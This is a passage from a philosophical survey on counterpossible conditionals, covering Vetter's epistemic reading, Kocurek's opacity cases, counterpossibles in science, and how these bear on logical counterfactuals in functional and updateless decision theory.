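One argument for this assumption starts from a point that Kocurek makes. If the way we present an object is irrelevant to circumstantial counterfactuals, perhaps the way we present a state of affairs is too, and sentences that are true in the same possible worlds arguably present the same state of affairs. Neither "Hobbes squared the circle" nor "Hobbes squared the circle and the children cared" is true in any possible world, so the two should be interchangeable as antecedents. If Hobbes had squared the circle and the children had cared, the children would have cared. It follows that if Hobbes had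 squared the circle, the children would have cared. This argument doesn't depend on names, but non-vacuists will deny that the two antecedents are interchangeable. It also relies on the rule that if two things were the case, each of them would be, which is not valid under (COUNT) when the antecedent is impossible.

Other tests don't clearly support an epistemic reading of the Hobbes pair. Wolfgang Schwarz agrees that names behave differently under epistemic and non-epistemic modals, but he finds that "actually" does too. "I could have been taller than I actually am" makes sense, while "I might be taller than I actually am" does not. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have been more famous than he actually was" also makes sense, and it seems true, whereas the version with "less famous" seems false. That suggests the counterpossible is non-trivial but not epistemic. The evidence is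 weak, though, because the treasure hunter could also say that the treasure would have been further away than it actually was, so the test may work for "might" but not for "would".

### Opacity when the antecedent is possible

Some non-vacuists, including Brogaard and Salerno, say that swapping two names for the same thing is safe if the antecedent is possible. Kocurek thinks this is the wrong restriction. Suppose that Superman and Lois could not have had the same parents. It still seems fine to infer from "If Superman and Lois had had the same parents, Lois would have had a brother" the same sentence with "Clark Kent" in place of "Superman", although both antecedents are impossible.

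He also describes a case where the antecedent is possible but the swap seems to fail. A rocket with an accurate map of the solar system is heading for the object labelled "Hesperus". Its home base sends an instruction to check whether Hesperus is Phosphorus, to continue if it is not, and to come home if it is. The rocket finds that Hesperus is Phosphorus and turns back. Compare:

- If the rocket had kept going, it would have hit Hesperus.
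- If the rocket had kept going, it would have hit Phosphorus.

The rocket could have continued, for example because of a computer fault. But according to its instructions, it would have continued only if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus. People with non-vacuist intuitions should therefore accept the sentence about Hesperus and reject the one about Phosphorus.

A vacuist will answer that if the rocket had continued, something would have gone wrong with it, and Hesperus would still have been Phosphorus. This assumes that nothing impossible would have happened if something possible had, as Nolan's Strangeness of Impossibility Condition guarantees. Kocurek gives a counterexample to this: "If Lewis were right about modality, modal realism would be true." Modal realism is Lewis's view that other possible worlds are as real as ours. Suppose it is necessarily false. Lewis could still have been right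 about modality, by holding different views. Yet the sentence seems true, because we hold his actual views fixed.

Kocurek's survey mentions another counterexample, from David Vander Laan. A student writes a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the natural numbers, and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The conditional "If the program printed this, Peano arithmetic would be consistent" seems false. But the program could print it because of a malfunction, and Peano arithmetic would then still be consistent.

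Kocurek proposes a different rule for names. Suppose that if A were the case, Hesperus would have some property. To conclude that Phosphorus would have it too, we need the further premise that if A were the case, Hesperus would still be Phosphorus. We usually take this premise for granted, so we swap the names without noticing. Kocurek compares this to belief. If Aisha believes that Hesperus is a planet and that Hesperus is Phosphorus, we can conclude that she believes that Phosphorus is a planet, provided she draws the logical consequences of her beliefs.

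If Kocurek is right about the rocket, Vetter's test classifies far too much as epistemic. Opacity would not be special to counterpossibles, so any counterfactual might count as epistemic by her test. If they all did, there would be no circumstantial counterfactuals for (COUNT) and (COUNT*) to describe. Kocurek recommends that non-vacuists accept this result, but he argues only that people who think some counterpossibles are non-trivial should also think that ordinary counterfactuals can be opaque. Vetter can reply that the rocket sentences differ only on an epistemic reading, and that on a circumstantial reading the rocket would have malfunctioned and hit Venus, whatever we call the planet.

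Kocurek's distinction between being about representations and being sensitive to them challenges the epistemic reading more directly. If a sentence about a planet can be sensitive to the planet's names, opacity doesn't show that the sentence is about anyone's evidence.

However, he finds the case against opaque circumstantial counterfactuals fairly compelling, and says one might even make insensitivity to representations part of the definition of "circumstantial". That definition would protect Vetter's test, but "epistemic" would then cover every use of "would" that is sensitive to representations, and she would still need to show that all such uses are about evidence.

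Some uses of counterfactuals may be sensitive to representations for another reason. Kocurek's survey describes a view he developed with Ethan Jerzak, on which some counterfactuals shift the conventions we use to interpret words. In 2006, astronomers redefined "planet" so that it no longer applied to Pluto, partly because many similar objects would otherwise have counted as planets. "If Pluto were a planet, dozens of other objects would also be planets" seems true if we imagine a different definition. It seems false if we keep the definition and imagine a larger Pluto, since that would not affect the other objects. Kocurek and Jerzak use such shifts to explain why counterfactuals about false logical theories can seem non-trivial. Like Vetter, they distinguish a trivial reading from a non-trivial one, but their non-trivial reading depends on conventions, not evidence.

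In *Are Counterpossibles Epistemic?*, Dohrn (2021) raises an objection about people who know about the distinction between the readings. He says that Vetter must also explain why we tend to overlook it. He suggests on her behalf that our judgements about a counterpossible depend on our judgements about a related indicative conditional (one with "did" or "will" in place of "would"). In an example from his article on science, a physics teacher says that if the classical theory of the atom had been true, the Stern–Gerlach experiment would not have revealed the effects of spin. A physicist who did not yet know the result could have said, "If the classical theory is true, the experiment will not reveal any such effects." The teacher may simply be taking up that physicist's point of view.

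But Dohrn also gives two reasons to doubt the explanation. First, non-vacuists can use the distinction too, to set aside intuitions that come from an epistemic reading and keep the rest as evidence for their view. Second, the intuitions tend to survive even when we clearly intend the non-epistemic reading. The second reason is more serious for Vetter. If we know about both readings, choose the non-epistemic one, and still judge that the children would not have cared, then confusing the readings does not explain our judgement. Vetter could answer, with Williamson, that it is hard to tell which reading one is using, but that would also make her own explanation harder to test.

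### Counterpossibles in science

Examples from science are a harder test because they don't involve swapping names, and the people who use them know that the antecedent is impossible. One pair comes from Matthias Jenny's 2018 work on computability theory, which studies the problems that algorithms can solve. The *validity problem* is to determine whether a given formula of first-order logic is valid, and the *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop. No algorithm solves either problem, and none can determine which statements of arithmetic are true. But a solution to the validity problem would provide a solution to the halting problem, and would not provide one for arithmetic. Jenny therefore counts the first of these as true and the second as false:

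- If an algorithm solved the validity problem, an algorithm would solve the halting problem.
- If an algorithm solved the validity problem, an algorithm would determine the truths of arithmetic.

Jenny argues that we understand *reducibility* through such conditionals. Problem A is reducible to problem B exactly when A would be solvable by an algorithm if B were. If all counterpossibles were true, arithmetical truth would be reducible to the validity problem, but it is not.

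An epistemic reading has trouble explaining the difference between these sentences if Jenny's account is right. A proof that leads from the antecedent to the consequent does look a little like evidence that leads from an assumption to a conclusion. But if nobody had discovered how to turn solutions to the validity problem into solutions to the halting problem, the reduction would still exist, and on that account the conditional about the halting problem would still be true, even though nobody's evidence would support it. Vetter could appeal to the evidence of an ideal mathematician, but then the reading would have little to do with what any actual person knows.

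Dohrn, who is undecided about vacuism, defends it here without an epistemic reading. He suggests that a counterfactual seems true when we have an argument from its antecedent to its consequent that ignores whether the antecedent is possible. It seems false when we have such an argument for the opposite consequent and none for the consequent. In the halting case, the argument is that there is a method for transforming the solutions, which the arithmetic case lacks.

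Dohrn says that these impressions can help us classify problems correctly even if all the conditionals are in fact true, just as false everyday ideas about physics can lead to good predictions. Mathematicians then replace the intuitive notion with a precise one, using an *oracle machine*, an abstract computer that is given the answers to problem B. They ask whether the machine can use them to work out the answers to A. It doesn't matter whether any algorithm could have supplied the answers to B.

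This is a good reply to the claim that computability theory *needs* false counterpossibles. But it leaves open whether any counterpossibles are false, since non-vacuists can say the impressions are a good guide because they are correct.

Peter Tan's 2019 example is "If diamond had not been covalently bonded, it would have conducted electricity better." Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, are part of what makes something diamond, so Tan takes the antecedent to be impossible. He argues that we need the sentence to explain why diamond is a poor conductor. An epistemic reading is especially implausible here, because the explanation is about diamond's structure, not what anyone knows.

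Dohrn replaces Tan's sentence with one about the matter that makes up a diamond, which says that this matter would have been a better conductor if something had undone its covalent bonding. The matter would no longer have been diamond, but the new sentence still explains why it conducts poorly now. This seems right, and dispositionalists can accept it, since matter can have a disposition to conduct better if its bonds change. Dohrn admits that such a replacement may not always be available.

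Some scientific models are harder to replace in this way because they describe things as they could not be. Biologists may model a population of rabbits as a continuous quantity, though rabbits come in whole numbers. McLoone considers what would happen if a population satisfied the assumptions of the logistic equation, a standard model of population growth. The claim that it would eventually reach the largest size its environment can support seems true, while the claim that it would die out seems false. Dohrn thinks biologists could instead derive results about an imaginary population and then say how far real rabbits resemble it. He also objects that examples like these mostly come from philosophers, not from scientists' own work.

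An experiment later addressed part of this objection. McLoone, Grützner and Stuart (2023), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, gave 86 biologists two counterfactual versions of a well-known biological model, each with an antecedent that many philosophers would call impossible. The biologists consistently judged one true and the other false, and explained their answers by the mathematical relationship between antecedent and consequent. Whether they thought the antecedent was possible made no apparent difference.

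So philosophers are not alone in distinguishing between counterpossibles. The biologists' explanations also count against an epistemic reading, because they concern what follows from the model, not anyone's evidence. But the results don't refute vacuism, because Dohrn's account predicts the same judgements, since there is a mathematical argument from the model's assumptions to only one of the two consequents.

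## What the division means for the logical counterfactuals of decision theory

This section applies the division between circumstantial and epistemic readings in Vetter's 2016 paper to a problem in decision theory, which her paper does not discuss. Some decision theorists want an agent to ask what would happen if a mathematical function gave an output that it does not give. To answer, the agent must evaluate a logical counterfactual (or counterlogical), which supposes a false statement of logic or mathematics.

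### From UDT to FDT

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces an opaque box and a transparent box that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor, who has already left, put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both.

Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) judge an act by what it would cause. Taking both boxes cannot change what is in them and always yields $1,000 more than taking one, so they take both. Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) judge an act by how good it would be to learn that they had done it. They take one box because doing so is strong evidence that it is full.

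Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent follows the policy that looks best before taking its observations into account. A policy assigns an act to each possible observation. To compare options, the agent must work out what would follow if its own program returned one output or another. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a discussion thread to which Dai contributed, describes a fixed subroutine for "mathematical intuition" in the first version of UDT. The problem of false mathematical suppositions was therefore already present in that subroutine. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) chose policy selection and logical counterfactuals as the two ideas to build on.

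Functional decision theory (FDT) made the supposition explicit. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output of that function would be best. The predictor has an accurate model of the agent, so agent and model are like two calculators working out the same sum. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give the expected utility of an act *a* in this form:

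U(*a*) = Σₛ P(my algorithm outputs *a* □→ *s*) × u(*a*, *s*)

Here *s* ranges over states of the world, such as the opaque box being full. The arrow □→ stands for "if … were the case, … would be the case", P is the agent's probability that the counterfactual is true, and u(*a*, *s*) is the value of doing *a* in state *s*. The formula for CDT is the same except that the antecedent is "I do *a*".

A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the agent's function outputs "one box", there is no possible world where it outputs "two boxes" for the same input, just as there is none where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. So at least one of the agent's suppositions is the antecedent of a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They think the difficulty is technical, because mathematicians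 reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. But those mathematicians don't yet know whether their conjectures are contradictory, whereas an agent may already know what its function outputs.

### Newcomb's problem with trivial counterpossibles

If Vetter is right, FDT's counterpossibles are all trivial on the circumstantial reading. They are all true under Lewis's rule and (COUNT*), and all false under (COUNT). To illustrate, we can put each result into FDT's formula for a case with a perfect predictor and an agent that is certain of its own output.

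Suppose that counterpossibles are all true and that the agent's function outputs "one box". The value of one box is $1,000,000, since the box is full. For two boxes, the antecedent is impossible, so "the box would be full" and "the box would be empty" are both true, and each gets probability 1. The formula adds $1,001,000 for the full box to $1,000 for the empty one, which makes $1,002,000. The other values follow in the same way:

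| Counterpossibles | Actual output | Value of one box | Value of two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,002,000 |
| All true | Two boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| All false | One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| All false | Two boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

If counterpossibles are all true, the option that the agent does not choose always looks better, so no output can satisfy FDT. If they are all false, the chosen option always looks better, and an agent that takes two boxes has no reason to change. (The table assumes that counterfactuals about the actual output match the facts. (COUNT) does not guarantee this, because it is unclear whether anything has a disposition whose stimulus is a mathematical truth.)

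The agent's uncertainty about its own output helps only a little. If counterpossibles are all true and the agent gives each output a probability of one half, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking two is worth $501,500. But once the agent is more than about 99.8% confident that it will take one box, taking two looks better again.

Schwarz reaches a similar result in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) from proofs by contradiction, such as the proof that there is no largest prime. In these proofs, mathematicians accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. So if FDT agents take one box, it is true that had FDT recommended two boxes, the opaque box would have been empty, and also true that it would have contained a million dollars and a round square.

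The trouble is easy to reproduce in a program that chooses by searching for proofs, one of the two approaches Soares and Fallenstein explore in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. If a program choosing between $5 and $10 proves that it will take the $5, it can also prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing", because in standard logic a conditional with a false antecedent is true. It may then take the $5 for that reason. A common remedy is to make the program take a different action whenever it proves which one it will take.

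*Contaminated Worlds Theory* uses the same logic to propose a speculative test. Only a false output leads to a contradiction when supposed, so an agent could suppose each option in turn, discard those that lead to a contradiction, and choose the one that remains. At best, this could reveal what the function outputs. If the function outputs "two boxes", supposing "one box" leads to a contradiction, and the test selects two boxes. The agent is no better off than if all counterpossibles were false.

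### The epistemic reading and evidential decision theory

Vetter's division leaves the epistemic reading, on which the formula measures how strongly the agent's evidence supports each state on the assumption that its function outputs *a*. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares get the same figures by giving the agent a graph of what depends on what, including what depends on its function, and calculating the effects of setting the function's output directly. They do not know how an agent could work out such a graph from experience.

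Chris_Leong (2019), who is close to the decision theorists, independently proposes something like Vetter's epistemic reading. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* argues that logical counterfactuals are more about one's knowledge of the world than about the world itself. Suppose two people must each choose A or B. A predictor knows that both will choose A whether she tells them that the other will choose A or that the other will make the same choice as they do. Although the people and the outcome are the same in both cases, someone who hears that the other will choose A should treat that choice as fixed, while someone who hears that the choices will match should treat the other's choice as depending on their own.

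But if the agent only asks what its evidence supports, FDT may be no different from EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares mention "an evidential version of FDT" that conditions on logical facts. They do not adopt it, because they have no definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences.

Soares and Fallenstein designed XOR Blackmail as a case against EDT. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. The predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if either there are no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. The letter explains all this.

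Suppose the chance of termites is 10%. Once the letter arrives, paying means that there are no termites, so it costs $1,000. Refusing means that there are termites and costs $1,000,000. A follower of EDT therefore pays. But compare the policies before any letter arrives:

- An agent who would refuse loses $1,000,000 in 10% of cases, an average of $100,000.
- An agent who would pay has termites just as often, and in the other 90% of cases also pays $1,000, so the average loss is $100,900.

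(Levinstein and Soares charge the $1,000 even when no letter comes, which makes the average $101,000, but refusing is still better.)

Both calculations use an epistemic reading, but only one includes the letter in the evidence. An agent that chooses policies, as UDT requires, can therefore avoid paying without using any special counterfactuals. An EDT agent that chose a policy in advance could do the same.

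*Operationalizing FDT* separates two steps that an FDT agent might take when it supposes an output. The agent can forget whatever depends on that output, such as the arrival of the letter, and it can cut the links between the output and whatever influences it. If it only forgets, it follows a variant of EDT. If it does both, it follows a version of CDT that includes logical dependence. The post leaves open which is better.

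It also describes a harder form of the blackmail. Early in life, before ever thinking about policies, someone finds a proof that they will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money doesn't affect whether they die soon, but given the proof, it would be excellent news. They had not chosen a policy before finding the proof, so they would have to set aside the proof itself.

Cutting links matters most in the Smoking Lesion problem. In this imaginary case, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes people to love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of fatal cancer, compared with 1% for everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and surviving is worth $1,000,000. If the agent's evidence links smoking perfectly to the lesion, the expected value is $990,000 for not smoking and $11,000 for smoking. Newcomb's problem has the same figures, so an agent who relies on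 them will take one box there and refuse to smoke here. Choosing a policy in advance does not help, because there is no observation to set aside.

Yudkowsky and Soares want their agent both to take one box and to smoke. They say the prediction depends on the agent's function, while the cancer does not. This looks like a claim about how the world works, not about evidence. If the claim requires counterpossibles that are non-trivial on a circumstantial reading, it is incompatible with Vetter's division.

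How much this matters depends on whether Smoking Lesion is a good test. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is confused and recommend abandoning it. The agent must be unsure of its own desires, since an agent who had already noticed a love of smoking would learn nothing more about the lesion by smoking. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) uses it as the main example because it seems relatively uncontroversial. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a version where the lesion affects the agent's decision rule instead. Knowing one's desires would then not settle whether one has the lesion, so the disagreement between the readings could return. The paper argues that FDT agents should still smoke, because what other people with the same decision function do makes no difference to them.

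The epistemic reading also needs some adjustment for an agent that is certain of its output. The usual definition of the probability of *s* given *a* divides by the probability of *a*, which is zero for every option the agent is sure it will not take. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a follower of EDT who is certain that she will take $1 instead of $100 cannot consider the $100. A little doubt may not help. If she believes that she would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray had disturbed her brain, and that she would then need a $1,000 check-up, she will still take the $1.

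Vetter has a natural way to deal with this. The treasure hunter's answer relies on what she knew before she found the treasure. An agent could likewise rely on what it knew before it worked out its output. Chris_Leong recommends erasing such knowledge, and *Operationalizing FDT* suggests going back to an earlier stage of an algorithm that gradually learns mathematical facts. Neither gives a general rule for how much to forget.

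### Kocurek's way of making the supposition possible

All of this assumes that the agent's supposition is impossible. Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024) that it usually need not be. He favours CDT but accepts FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument.

He points out that "my algorithm" may refer to one particular function in every world, or it may be a description that picks out, in each world, whichever function the agent uses there. Similarly, "The number of planets could have been odd" is true even though there are eight planets and eight could not have been odd. A particular function could not have had a different output, but the agent could have used a different function. So if "my algorithm" is a description, "my algorithm outputs two boxes" is contingent, and the counterfactual is not a counterpossible.

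Kocurek thinks this reading gives the results FDT's defenders want in Newcomb's problem and Smoking Lesion. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent had used an algorithm that takes two boxes, the predictor would probably have noticed. In Smoking Lesion, the agent's algorithm does not cause the lesion, so the agent may as well smoke. He also thinks the reading suits most people better, since they do not know which function describes their decisions, and their calculations should reflect that uncertainty.

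Schwarz had similarly suggested that the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". Yudkowsky and Soares considered letting the agent imagine that it used a different function, but rejected the idea. They argue that the predictor predicts the *actual* function, so the agent must still imagine that function behaving differently. Kocurek's reading avoids this problem in ordinary cases because the predictor aims to predict the agent, and would have modelled whatever function the agent used.

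However, the change of function may not affect everything FDT's defenders want it to. They hold that two calculators on opposite sides of the universe depend on the same sum even if they share no history. But if I had used a different algorithm, a distant stranger who happens to share my actual one would presumably still have used it. So Kocurek's reading may not give me a reason to cooperate with that stranger.

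For the same reason, it avoids one of Schwarz's objections. Suppose that having a child would make me miserable, but that my father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, I would probably not exist, so FDT requires me to have a child. On Kocurek's reading, if I had used a different algorithm, my father's would not have changed.

The exception is an agent that is certain which function it uses and would remain certain under the supposition. Let δ name the function that the agent actually uses, and let δ̂ mean "the function I use". Kocurek's condition, Counterfactual Robustness, is that the agent gives probability 1 to δ̂ = δ both on the supposition that δ̂ outputs *a* and on the supposition that δ does. Given some modest further assumptions, the two readings then lead to the same calculation, and the agent is again considering an impossible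 world. This violates Nolan's Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, because the agent supposed something possible and could have considered a world where it uses another function. Few people are this certain, but an artificial agent that can read its own source code might be, and FDT's defenders had such agents in mind.

Vetter can accept Kocurek's reading. Replacing "the function I use" with "δ" can change whether a counterfactual is true, but her opacity test covers only names. A description can pick out different things in different worlds regardless of anyone's evidence, so the two counterfactuals can both be circumstantial and still differ in truth value.

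The test is less helpful when the supposition really is impossible. Suppose "δ" and "ε" are two names for the same function, one used for the agent and one for the predictor's model. FDT's defenders say that ε would have a different output if δ did, so swapping the names should make no difference. They want counterfactuals that are non-trivial but *not* opaque. Vetter would have to argue, as she does for the Hobbes pair, that whatever makes these counterfactuals non-trivial would also produce opacity elsewhere.

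### Probabilities under an impossible supposition

Agents that are certain of their function still need a theory of counterpossibles. Impossible worlds could give counterpossibles truth values, but Schwarz doubts that the resulting probabilities would obey the usual axioms. An agent that supposes a function has a different output presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the function does not have that output. The agent is then certain of some statements but not of what follows from them, which the axioms forbid. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem by James Joyce that assumes probabilities obey the axioms.

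Kocurek illustrates the worry with the supposition "A and not A". If A and not-A both get probability 1, their probabilities don't add up to 1, as the probability axioms require. He answers by distinguishing the agent's logical words from those of the theorist who describes the agent. Under the supposition, the agent may use "not" in an unusual sense that gives "A and not A" probability 1. The theorist uses "not" in its ordinary sense, so the theorist's "A and not A" still has probability 0. Because the axioms concern the theorist's words, the agent's probabilities can obey them.

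Kocurek's account builds on his and Jerzak's view that counterfactuals can shift linguistic conventions. To evaluate a counterpossible, the agent considers pairs of a world and an interpretation that make the antecedent true, and checks whether they also make the consequent true. Kocurek admits that context must determine which interpretations are reasonable, so part of the original problem remains.

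*Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists several ways to suppose that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Addition might work differently for just those two numbers, "1048" might name a different number, or the digits to the right of the equals sign might be in base 16. Each has different consequences. Schwarz similarly asks whether FDT's outputs for other problems would stay the same if its output for one problem were different. If they would not, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another. Giving "two boxes" a new meaning does not empty a box, so the agent also needs a reason to pair the new interpretation with a world where the predictor acted differently.

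### Doing without logical counterfactuals

Pragmatic FDT, a recent proposal, avoids the question of what would be true if a function had a different output. The agent first works out what a follower of CDT would do. It then looks for processes that match its own decision process, using ordinary methods such as comparing code, testing many inputs or checking a predictor's record. If it finds a likely match, it calculates what each choice would be worth if the matching process gave the corresponding output. It departs from CDT only if that increases its expected utility.

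For example, let *p* be the probability that Newcomb's predictor runs an accurate simulation of the agent, and suppose that otherwise the contents of the box have nothing to do with the agent's choice. Taking one box instead of two gains $999,000 if there is a simulation and loses $1,000 if there isn't, so the agent should take one box if *p* is more than 0.1%. If the predictor relies on a gene that correlates with taking two boxes, the agent finds no match with its decision process and takes both. It smokes in Smoking Lesion for the same reason.

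This is compatible with all counterpossibles being trivial, because the agent follows a rule for calculating and does not need any counterpossible to be true. But the rule still assigns the simulation a matching output for choices that the agent will not make. Its defenders can justify this by how well agents who follow it do, though Schwarz denies that there is a neutral measure of that. For instance, an agent who has already received a blackmail letter does better by paying, even if agents who refuse receive fewer letters.
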